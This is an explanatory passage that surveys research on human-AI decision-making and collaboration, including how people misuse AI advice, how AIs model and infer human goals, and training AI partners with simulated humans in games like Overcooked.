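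The error can be very large for a rare disease. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Based on one flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of being sick. If the doctor and the AI use independent evidence, a second flag raises the chance to 83.1%, so advice can be very valuable even when neither source is much use alone. But if the AI uses the same evidence as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients, the chance stays at 6.5% after the second flag, and a doctor who assumed independence would believe it was 83.1%.

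Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of advice equals what a person would gain by using the AI's information perfectly, minus what they lose by using it imperfectly. If the loss is larger than the gain, they do worse with the AI than without it.

To work out when this happens, they use a model in which the task is to estimate a number, such as the size of a tumour, and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each see some of a large set of small, independent clues. The strength of their evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Write *τ*<sub>0</sub> for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ*<sub>H</sub> for the person's clues and *τ*<sub>A</sub> for the AI's. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected losses are:

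- person alone: 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>)
- AI alone: 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>)
- person with advice who counts shared clues twice: 1/*T* + 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub>/*T*², where *T* = *τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>

Setting *τ*<sub>0</sub> and *τ*<sub>H</sub> to 1 and the overlap to two-thirds gives these losses, where lower is better:

| AI's precision | Person alone | With advice, used perfectly | With advice, shared clues counted twice | AI alone |
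|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

In the top row, the AI's information could have lowered the person's loss by 0.017, but counting clues twice raises it by 0.024, so informative advice leaves her with a higher loss. This can't happen to someone who combines evidence correctly, because she could always ignore the advice.

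The overlap determines what happens as the AI gets stronger. With both other precisions still at 1:

- If the overlap is below 1/2, even a weak AI helps the person, and the two together do best until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. At an overlap of 0.45, that happens at a precision of about 1.55.
- If the overlap is between 1/2 and 3/4, a weak AI does harm. At two-thirds, advice starts to help at a precision of 0.67, and the AI does better alone from about 1.11.
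- If the overlap is above 3/4, the person with advice is never the best choice. The person should work alone until the AI's precision matches hers, and then the AI should take over.

(The upper limit of 3/4 comes from the general formula 1/2 + *τ*<sub>H</sub>/(2(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>)).)

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That assumes the AI can keep finding evidence. In their model, the AI's precision is limited by the clues it can access, so it may never become precise enough to replace the person if much of the evidence never reaches it. The results are also purely theoretical. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in a real setting, such as medical diagnosis, to future work.

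### Less effort with a better AI

Advice can also change how hard people work. Suppose a recruiter who checks an AI's recommendations catches 60% of its mistakes and never overrules a correct one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking raises accuracy by 15 points, to 90%. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking adds only 9 points. A recruiter who thinks checking is worth the effort only if it adds at least 10 points will check the weaker AI and accept whatever the stronger one recommends. The firm therefore gets 90% accuracy with the weaker AI but only 85% with the stronger one.

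In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua develops a formal model of this problem and tests it in a preregistered field experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. According to Big Think, recruiters given a better AI did worse than those given a poorer one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and didn't improve over time. Recruiters with the poorer AI stayed more alert and got better at both the task and working with the AI.

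If this holds for radiologists, a clinic can't assume that its model of a radiologist will stay accurate after the AI is upgraded. Suppose the model correctly estimates that she catches 60% of the old AI's mistakes. She may catch a much smaller share of the new AI's mistakes, partly because they are harder to spot and partly because she has less reason to look for them. Unless the clinic measured her accuracy again, it would expect too much from her review. Less effort isn't always bad, since she can spend the time she saves on films that the AI reads almost perfectly on other patients. But the clinic needs to know which films she has read carefully herself.

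### What a delegated case reveals

A radiologist who knows that the AI deferred on a film can infer that the film is hard, and she can also revise her estimate of the chance of disease. Suppose 10% of all films show disease, and the clinic sends her only those that the AI rates between 30% and 70% likely to show it. About half of these show disease. She finds a faint mark that doubles the odds of disease. If she treats the film as an ordinary one, the odds rise from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of 18%. If she takes into account how the clinic selects films, the odds rise from 1 to 2, a probability of 67% (assuming her evidence is independent of the AI's). She would report no disease in the first case and disease in the second.

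Telling people that a case was delegated is therefore a kind of advice, and it can be useful. Bondi and colleagues found that people judged conservation images significantly better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

This knowledge can cause errors when the selection rule changes. Suppose the clinic starts sending the radiologist some random films that the AI called normal, to audit the AI or to check whether she has recovered from fatigue. If she still assumes that half of her films show disease, she'll raise too many false alarms on the random ones. The clinic would then underrate her and might stop sending her films that she reads well.

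### What people expect of the AI

People also have models of the AI, and these can be wrong too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% correctly on average, while the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong, whether people found them easy or hard.

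Other participants then predicted performance on these questions, 222 for a random person and 911 for ChatGPT. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, predicted performance was about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants knew that ChatGPT was somewhat different from a person, but they still expected a question's difficulty for people to matter much more for ChatGPT than it did.

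The same assumption distorts what people learn from seeing the AI succeed or fail. Suppose strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 20%. A weak student is six times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem (30% against 5%) but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence that a student is weak. But if an AI fails a fifth of problems at every level, failing an easy problem is no more informative than failing a hard one. Yet participants lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem, and raised them more after it solved a hard one.

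Dreyfuss and Raux then let people divide work between a human and an AI. Humans solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of another, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants chose between the two 60 times, seeing the result each time, then decided who should do ten more problems from each set. Assigning the first set to the human and the second to the AI is best, with an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI does everything.

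When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all the problems, and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but the difference suggests that presentation alone can change how people divide work with an AI. The 34% also shows that 60 rounds of feedback don't necessarily correct a person's wrong model of the AI. Someone who assumes that ability is general sees the AI do far better on one set of problems and concludes that it must be better at the other.

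The error can also make people use a good AI too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were understandable mistakes, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were baffling, like recommending baby food. The parents who saw understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles 49% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw baffling ones.

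Dreyfuss and Raux's evidence is about how people judge an AI. They don't claim that results from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, describe the best systems, but the problem arises wherever an AI's strengths differ from people's. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which AI assistance improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. A radiologist who sees an AI miss an obvious fracture may stop trusting it on faint nodules, even if it is excellent at finding those.

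### Training the AI for an expected response

If designers can predict how people use advice, they can train the AI to give advice that suits them. The training method that Mahmood and colleagues propose relies on the threshold rule described earlier. Under that rule, a person with confidence *C* keeps her own answer with probability *F*(*C*), so the team's expected error on one image is

*F*(*C*) × (person's error) + (1 − *F*(*C*)) × (AI's error)

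Training the AI can't change the person's error, so to minimise the total, training should weight each image by 1 − *F*(*C*), the chance that the person will use the AI's answer. With the evenly spread thresholds of the earlier example, a mistake on an image she is 60% sure about counts four times as much in training as a mistake on one she is 90% sure about.

Mahmood and colleagues tested this on real people with photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. In a pilot study, 206 people classified images without help. The researchers treated agreement among them as a measure of confidence and trained a network to predict it for other images. They then trained a standard AI and a "complementary" AI that used the weight 1 − *C*. A fully trained AI would have been so accurate that people could add little, so the researchers stopped training each one at about 65% accuracy. They randomly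 assigned people to one of the two AIs and got usable data from 130, who each classified 18 images.

| Images | Standard AI alone | Complementary AI alone | People with standard AI | People with complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dog breeds | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The complementary AI was less accurate overall than the standard AI, but people made better decisions with it because they used its help with dogs and mostly ignored its mistakes on objects. People using the standard AI did worse than it did alone.

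The table also shows that if the assumed response were wrong and people accepted every recommendation, they would be 67% accurate with the complementary AI and 73% accurate with the standard one. The subjects clearly didn't behave that way, but tired or hurried people might.

Mahmood and colleagues used simulated people to test smaller errors in the assumed response. They trained the AI for one distribution of thresholds and then drew the simulated people's thresholds from another. The AI trained this way usually still beat the standard AI, except when the true thresholds were mostly very low or very high. It also kept its advantage when people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. But every simulated person followed some version of the threshold rule, so only the experiment with real people could test whether such a rule was a good enough model of how people respond.

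The rule also leaves out any loss of trust. An AI that gets only 63% of easy objects right makes the kind of mistake that lowered people's opinion of ChatGPT. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) adds this loss of trust to the human model. A person still keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability *r*, the share of her confident cases on which the AI agrees with her.

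Suppose the AI disagrees with a radiologist on 40% of the films she is sure about, so *r* = 0.6. On the films she is unsure about, she is right 50% of the time and the AI 80%. Her accuracy on those films is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If the AI always agreed with her when she was sure, her accuracy on the uncertain films would be 70%, even if the AI was right on only 70% of them. A single AI often has to give up some accuracy on the uncertain films to agree with her on the films she is sure about.

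Amin, Yin and Khanna avoid the compromise by training two models. The aligned model learns to imitate people's answers where they are confident, and the complementary model learns the correct answers where they aren't. Ideally, the system would choose between the models based on the person's confidence in each case. That information is usually unavailable, so the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident. They prove a lower bound on the benefit that is proportional to (2*α* − 1)·*p*(1 − *p*), where *α* is people's accuracy when they are confident and *p* is the share of such cases. The guarantee is strongest when confident people are usually right and people are confident in half of cases.

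They evaluated the method on the same collection of photographs, with these results:

| Source of advice | Advice correct | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the assumed response | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive ensemble of two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the standard AI and 6% (4.2 percentage points) over the single behaviour-aware model.

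Amin, Yin and Khanna simulated all of these final decisions. They used the pilot data to simulate people's own answers and confidence, and simulated people's responses to the AI with the same rule they had designed the ensemble for. The results therefore show how much the method gains if the rule is right, but can't show whether the rule is right.

Part of the gain may come simply from the ensemble being a more accurate AI. The researchers again stopped training early, at about 65% accuracy, but two specialists that each stay near that limit can exceed it together, and the ensemble's advice was right 82.6% of the time. The ensemble alone would have scored 7.5 points higher than it did with the simulated people, so the result isn't complementarity.

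The assumed loss of trust may also be too large. In the simulation, the complementary model alone improved decisions by less than 1 point over the standard AI. In the earlier experiment, real people gained 7 points from a similar model, despite its many mistakes on easy objects. The images and models differed, and trust might fall further in a session longer than 18 images, but the comparison suggests that people lose less trust after mistakes than the rule predicts.

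If the rule is wrong, the aligned model could do harm. A radiologist who is sure of her reading might still look again if the AI disagreed, and she loses that check when the AI repeats her mistake. Under the rule, nothing is lost, because she would never have changed her mind. The aligned model is also trained to reproduce human judgement, so its agreement is very weak evidence that a confident reading is correct. If she treats that agreement as an independent opinion, she makes the error that turned 73% into 88%, and may skip a follow-up scan she would otherwise have ordered.

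### How much error a plan can tolerate

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) directly measures the loss from planning with a wrong human model. In the simplest case, two test results are relevant to a diagnosis, and the AI chooses which one a doctor sees for each patient. She infers the other from the correlation between them. She also estimates how much each result matters, and her estimate for each one improves only when she sees that result.

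*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* found that always showing the doctor the same test is best when the test results are unrelated. When they are correlated, she uses her estimates for both tests whichever one she sees, so showing her each of them early on can help. Guan and colleagues prove that the best plan is to vary the tests at first and then settle on a fixed choice.

Making this plan requires a model of the doctor, including her initial estimates and how fast she learns. In the tests, the AI received one wrong input at a time, and its plan was tried on a simulated doctor with the true values. Performance was the loss under the correct plan divided by the loss under the plan used. With errors of 10%, every plan kept at least 98.4% of the achievable performance. With errors of 50%, a wrong learning speed lowered performance by only 1.5%, but a wrong rule for how one result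 predicts the other lowered it by 19.0%. An error of 20% in that rule lowered performance by 5.9%, and halving the error to 10% cut that drop to about a quarter. The earlier bound on allocation errors shrinks in the same way.

This is encouraging for designers who can only roughly estimate the numbers in a human model. However, the result comes from a single synthetic case with two tests and no real people, and the simulated doctor always learned in the way the AI assumed. A related simulation by Guan and colleagues suggests that errors in the model's form can reduce performance much more. A designer who wrongly believed that the tests were unrelated would always show the same one. Even always showing the best single test achieved only 93% of the possible performance with a correlation of 0.5, and 53% with a correlation of 0.99.

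## Shared tasks: predicting a partner's actions and goals

When a radiologist and an AI write a report together, they make dozens of small decisions, and each partner's decisions change what the other should do next. The AI's model of the radiologist has to predict her next action, which depends on her goal. She rarely states that goal, so the AI also has to infer it from what she has done so far.

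### Two models of the next action

The usual starting point is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. They choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially with an action's value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular model of noisy choice in research on inferring what people want. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

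P(*a* | *s*) = e<sup>*βQ*(*s*, *a*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> e<sup>*βQ*(*s*, *b*)</sup>

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* that she could take. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total value she can expect if she takes action *a* and carries on from there. The constant *β* sets how reliably she picks the best action. (It has nothing to do with the penalty *β* in the loan experiment.) At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes close to never making a mistake.

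When two actions differ in value by *d*, a person chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*βd*</sup>). Suppose the radiologist can open last year's film or write her conclusion, and opening the film is worth 1 more. She opens it 73% of the time if *β* is 1 and 95% if *β* is 3. If opening it is worth only 0.1 more, the 95% drops to 57%. The model therefore predicts that people make mistakes more often when the better action is only slightly better.

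Behaviour cloning trains a neural network on recordings of people doing a task, so that it predicts a person's next action from the situation. It makes no assumption about what people want. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* compares this with assuming perfect play, meaning that everyone takes the shortest path to their goal. In the study, 190 online workers steered a marker across a grid towards an assigned goal, and at each turn they could move in one of four directions or stay put. When tested on people whose data was held back from training, a cloned model predicted 79% of moves, compared with 45% for the shortest-path assumption.

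Even at 79% accuracy, the clone would predict five moves in a row correctly only 31% of the time if its mistakes were independent. A clone also has no data on situations that the recorded people never reached. A Boltzmann-rational model can still make predictions in a new situation, because it calculates the value of each action from the goal, but it will be wrong wherever people systematically depart from the formula.

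### Working backwards to the goal

An AI can use Bayes' rule to infer a partner's goal from an action if it has a model of how likely that action is under each goal. The probability of a goal given the action is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of the action given that goal.

Suppose the radiologist either suspects that a nodule has grown or is finishing a routine report, and the two are equally likely. If she suspects growth, opening last year's film is worth 2 more than writing the conclusion. In a routine case, it is worth 1 less. With *β* = 1, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that she opens the film 88% of the time if she suspects growth and 27% if she doesn't. When she opens it, the estimated probability that she suspects growth rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 77%.

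But she may open old films out of habit, whatever she is looking for. If so, her choice is not evidence about her goal, and the estimate should stay at 50%. If she opens three old films in the same session, the system still multiplies the odds by about 3.3 each time and reaches 97%. More data from the same person makes the estimate even less accurate.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted person in a small grid, with one reward nearby and another further away. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the distant reward and walks to the near one. A system that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the near reward can't be worth much less to her than the far one. Suppose the near reward is worth 1, the far one is worth either 1 or 4 with equal probability, and walking has no cost. With *β* = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses the near reward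 50% of the time if the far one is worth 1, and 5% of the time if it is worth 4. After seeing her choose the near reward, the system therefore puts the probability that the far one is worth only 1 at 91%. That probability should have stayed at 50%, because a short-sighted person would have made the same choice in either case.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with several biases and scored each inference by the probability it gave to the person's true reward. Treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than leaving the starting probabilities unchanged. An approximate model of the bias did much better. Assuming the right kind of bias was often enough, even with the wrong strength. A model that treated short-sighted people as short-sighted, but used the wrong formula for it, still beat the Boltzmann-rational assumption.

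A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer if it is modelled correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so her actions revealed almost nothing about which set she had. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and merged otherwise. Observing her gave about as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

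People can also fail to notice an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't seen the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, losses were largest when the robot wrongly thought the person had considered the best option and the person also had options that the robot lacked. The robot could then infer nearly the opposite of what the person wanted.

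Freedman and colleagues prove that other errors about the options cancel out, with an average loss of zero, if the person would choose the same thing from the real options as from those the robot assumed, and if each mix-up is as likely as its reverse. A choice that the robot's model had ruled out is also useful, because it shows at once that the model is wrong. They recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default.

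### How far off the inferred goal can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove two theorems about whether a small error in the human model can make the inferred goal badly wrong. They represent the goal as a set of numbers, *θ*, such as the weights someone puts on speed and safety. The system estimates the goal by choosing the values, *θ̂*, that make the recorded actions most probable under its human model.

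They measure the error in the human model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one situation, this is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the predictions are exactly right. If she opens the old film 90% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.90/0.73) + 0.1 × log(0.10/0.27), or about 0.09.

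Their pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance *ε*, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by a divergence of less than *ε* in every situation and for every goal. Yet the squared error in this person's inferred goal is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the theorem doesn't rely on unlucky data.

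The proof constructs her by changing the model's predictions in a very narrow interval around each recorded action. If her goal is the true one, she is strongly drawn to actions inside those intervals. The intervals are so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, which keeps the divergence tiny. But the recorded actions all fall inside them, so those actions are strong evidence for a goal that the system's model considers unlikely. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived. She would have to be drawn to a turn of exactly 12.3 degrees but not especially to one of 12.4, and her preferences would have to match whatever actions the system happened to record.

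The optimistic theorem rules her out by assuming strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against *θ*. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature *c*. As a preference grows steadily stronger, an action can then go out of favour but can't come back into favour later. The theorem also needs the true goal to be identifiable, meaning that only one value of *θ* best explains the person's behaviour. Under these conditions,

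average of ‖*θ̂* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence

The left side averages over the sets of actions the system might have recorded. The divergence on the right counts only the person's true goal and the situations she gets into, so the model can be badly wrong about situations that never arise without increasing the divergence.

The proof is short if data is unlimited. Each possible goal gets a score, the average of −log(predicted probability) over the person's actions, and the system picks the goal *θ̂* with the lowest score. Because the curve bends by at least *c*, the true goal *θ* scores at least (*c*/2)‖*θ̂* − *θ*‖² higher than *θ̂*. No goal can score lower than the person's real action probabilities would, and the true goal's score exceeds that minimum by exactly the KL divergence. So (*c*/2)‖*θ̂* − *θ*‖² is at most the KL divergence.

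With *c* = 1 and a divergence of 0.09, the average squared error is at most 0.18, so the typical error is at most 0.42. With *c* = 0.01, the limit on the squared error is 18, which is useless if *θ* is between 0 and 1. The curve is this flat when the goal barely affects what people do. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-square grid in which going up is the best move when *θ* is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

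The bound on misallocated cases required no such assumption about how people choose. It also limited the loss of accuracy, whereas this theorem limits only the error in the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a small disagreement about goals leads to a large difference in results.

In their simulations of biased people, the error in the inferred goal rose steadily with the error in the human model. They also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, where the unknown goal was the position of the landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned this behaviour and mixed it with near-perfect play in varying proportions to get better and worse human models. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately it located the pad. Because the clone stood in for the true human,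 the test can't reveal errors that come from cloning itself.

### Training with a cloned partner

An AI that works alongside people needs far more practice than people have time to give it, so designers train it with simulated partners. Training with a copy of the AI, called self-play, is the easiest to set up. Self-play produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why an AI that assumes the other player will play well can fail in cooperation. In a small competitive game, the AI plans for the best opponent and expects a score of 3, but gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, it expects to reach 8 with its partner's help, but they get only 1 if the partner blunders, because the plan depended on the partner playing well.

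They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for 20 points. There were five kitchens. In one, neither cook could serve a dish alone, and in another, the two kept getting in each other's way. The training went as follows:

1. Record pairs of people playing together, about 16 recordings per kitchen, and split the recordings into two groups.
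2. Clone a player from each group. One clone becomes the training partner and the other a stand-in for a human in tests.
3. Train the AI in self-play at first, then gradually replace its partner with the training clone.
4. Test it with the stand-in, and then with real people.

Self-play AIs scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The AI trained with a clone did much better with the stand-in, which was a different clone. With real people, it outscored the self-play AIs in most kitchens, significantly in some. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulation, and the clone predicted real players less well than it predicted the stand-in.

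How the AI used the clone also mattered. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that computed nearly the best response to its human model. The planner did well when that model was the stand-in itself, but it could do much worse when the model was the training clone, because the two players got stuck. The clones were already prone to getting stuck, and sometimes walked into each other repeatedly before the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

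In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tried to train AI partners that could cope with kitchens they had never seen. AIs trained with an ordinary clone did worse with simulated humans than AIs trained by self-play. They attribute this to training that rewards the AI for exploiting the clone's errors, which leads the pair into situations that no recorded humans reached, where the clone is least reliable. They instead started with a clone that played almost perfectly and then adjusted it to the human recordings, reasoning that people usually play closer to perfectly than to randomly. The scarce human data then only had to teach the clone how people fall short of perfect play. AIs trained with these clones did best of all, though they too were tested only with simulated humans.

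### Training with many partners

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, an approach that needs no human recordings. The designer trains several AIs separately by self-play, each from a different random start, and saves copies throughout training so that the collection ranges from clumsy early versions to skilled later ones. A new AI then practises with the whole collection and learns to do well with all of them. According to *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, people preferred playing with this new AI.

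Training the partners separately is important because players who train together can settle on shared habits that outsiders don't know. Carroll and colleagues had also tried a population in 2019, but its members trained together, and the resulting AIs did about as badly with the stand-in as ordinary self-play AIs.

Later methods deliberately make the partners differ. Zhao and colleagues' 2023 method gives the population a bonus for varied behaviour. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for partners with different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. In its test with real people in one *Overcooked* kitchen, only the AI trained with these partners scored significantly more than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). The convention that self-play found worked well in only half of the situations where conventions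 mattered. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) varies the partners' rewards, for example by adding or subtracting points for picking up an onion, so that some partners favour a task that others avoid.

Training an AI with many simulated partners protects it against an error about human behaviour only if the partners differ in that behaviour. Fictitious Co-Play's partners range from clumsy to skilled, but they all learned by trying to maximise the same score, and none of them was tired or guessing at the AI's intentions. If every simulated radiologist opens the old film only when she suspects growth, an AI can train with a thousand of them and still misread a radiologist who opens it out of habit. Adding partners of the same kind makes the AI more robust to differences in skill but doesn't correct an error they all share.

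### Partners who interpret the AI's moves

Unlike most simulated partners, real people watch the AI and guess what it is about to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* gives the example of two players who must put out a fire with a hydrant and an extinguisher. The hydrant is closer to both players. An AI that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person responds to what she sees the AI doing, the AI can head for the hydrant and she will fetch the extinguisher.

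The researchers modelled such a person as expecting the AI to move roughly as people do and using Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its moves. They then trained three AIs, one with this simulated person, one with a plain clone and one by self-play, and added two that had trained with populations. Each AI played in 10,000 random grids with three kinds of simulated person. The scores below are averages, and higher is better.

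| Simulated person | Self-play AI | Fictitious Co-Play | Zhao and colleagues' population | Trained with clone | Trained with belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays like the self-play AI | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clone of human players | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The AIs trained with a specific human model do best when the person matches that model, and lose much of their advantage when they don't. Those trained with populations don't have the best score in any row, but they avoid the lowest scores. Zhao and colleagues' version has the highest minimum score of the five.

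The researchers then assigned 400 online workers to the five AIs, for 30 games each. The two players in a game couldn't communicate, and they scored by reaching matching goals without colliding. People did best with the AI trained with the belief model, significantly better than with the one trained with a clone (*p* < 0.0001). People's scores with the clone-trained AI and with Fictitious Co-Play didn't differ significantly, and both were higher than with self-play.

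This success doesn't mean that the belief model describes people accurately. In a related experiment in a simpler grid, people guessed which of two goals another player was pursuing, and the belief model matched their guesses only 58% of the time. A model that expected the other player to take the shortest route matched 50%. The AI may have done well mostly because it made its goal obvious, which would help under many different models of how people interpret what they see. In one layout, it moved upwards early to signal that it was going for the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star as well. The self-play AI gave no clear signal there, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same goal as it did.

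### Simulated users as test subjects

Designers also use simulated people to decide which AI to release, and here too a fairly accurate model can mislead them. Testing the five AIs only with the clone would have ranked the one trained with a clone first and the belief-model AI fourth, but real people did best with the belief-model AI. The clone predicted most individual moves correctly, but it didn't react to the AI as people do, and the difference between good and mediocre partners depended on that reaction.

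Clones may also vary less in their behavior than people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared cloned and real *Overcooked* players by each player's share of the deliveries and onion placements. The clones covered only part of the human range. The researchers conclude that scores with clones aren't enough to fully compare training methods.

For tasks that take place in conversation, a designer can ask a language model to play the person. Changing the instructions produces as many users as the designer wants, such as a hurried radiologist, a trainee or someone who distrusts AI. But they all come from the same model, so they can share its errors, as a population of game players can. If the model always states its goal clearly, so will the trainee and the hurried radiologist, and the tests won't reveal when an assistant is bad at guessing unstated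 goals. Having some real people use the same assistants can therefore show whether they prefer the same ones as the simulated users do, and whether the simulated users cover the range of what people do. A simulated user with a slightly wrong average score could still rank the assistants correctly, which is what the designer needs.

### Passing control back and forth

In a task with many steps, partners must decide at each step who should act. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models make this decision. A model and a person each controlled a marker in a maze, and the pair won when either marker reached the target. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own marker. Only one marker could move per turn, and the model chose whether to move its own marker, ask the person to move in a recommended direction, or leave the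 move entirely to the person.

The researchers first tested each model alone. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved at least 98% of the mazes, and Command R solved 22%. The researchers then varied whose marker was closer to the target. Either one route took five moves and the other seven, or both took five. When the person's route was not shorter, the three strong models almost always started by moving their own markers. When it was shorter, they involved the person on 77.5% to 82.5% of first turns. Command R involved the person in about 60% to 65% of its moves, regardless of whose marker was closer.

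How often an AI asks for help is therefore a poor measure of how well it collaborates. Command R may have asked because of its own weakness, while the other models asked mainly when the person could contribute something. But the four people in the experiment also wrote the paper, and each model played only 40 games per condition, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would collaborate with other people.

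On a first turn, none of the models handed over a move without a recommendation. Whether involving the person helps depends on how she responds. Suppose her route takes five moves and the AI's takes seven, and the AI leaves every move to her. If she moves the right way with probability *p* and otherwise moves one step further from the target, she gets 2*p* − 1 steps closer per turn on average and needs about 5/(2*p* − 1) turns. That is less than seven only if *p* is above 86%, so with a less reliable partner the AI should take the longer route itself.

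### Suggestions that a person can refuse

Many assistants can only make suggestions, and the person decides what to do. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that when such an assistant suggests whatever would be best for the task, it can leave people worse off than if they had no help.

Their two-step example can be put in medical terms. A junior doctor can give a cautious treatment, worth 0.5, or start an ambitious one that requires a second decision. The result of the ambitious treatment is worth 1 if she gets that decision right and −1 if she gets it wrong. Without advice, she always chooses the cautious treatment, and she would choose at random if she faced the second decision. The best plan is to start the ambitious treatment and then decide correctly, so the assistant suggests both steps. She accepts each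 suggestion with probability *α* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway.

If she rejects the first suggestion, she gets 0.5. If she accepts it, she faces the second decision. There she gets 1 if she accepts the next suggestion, and otherwise an average of zero. Her expected result is therefore

(1 − *α*) × 0.5 + *α* × *α*

This is more than 0.5 only if *α* is also more than 0.5. At *α* = 0.8 it is 0.74, but at *α* = 0.25 it is 0.44, because the assistant sometimes persuades her to choose the ambitious treatment and then usually fails to help her complete it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for single decisions, where someone who follows only some of a good aid's advice can do worse than with no aid.

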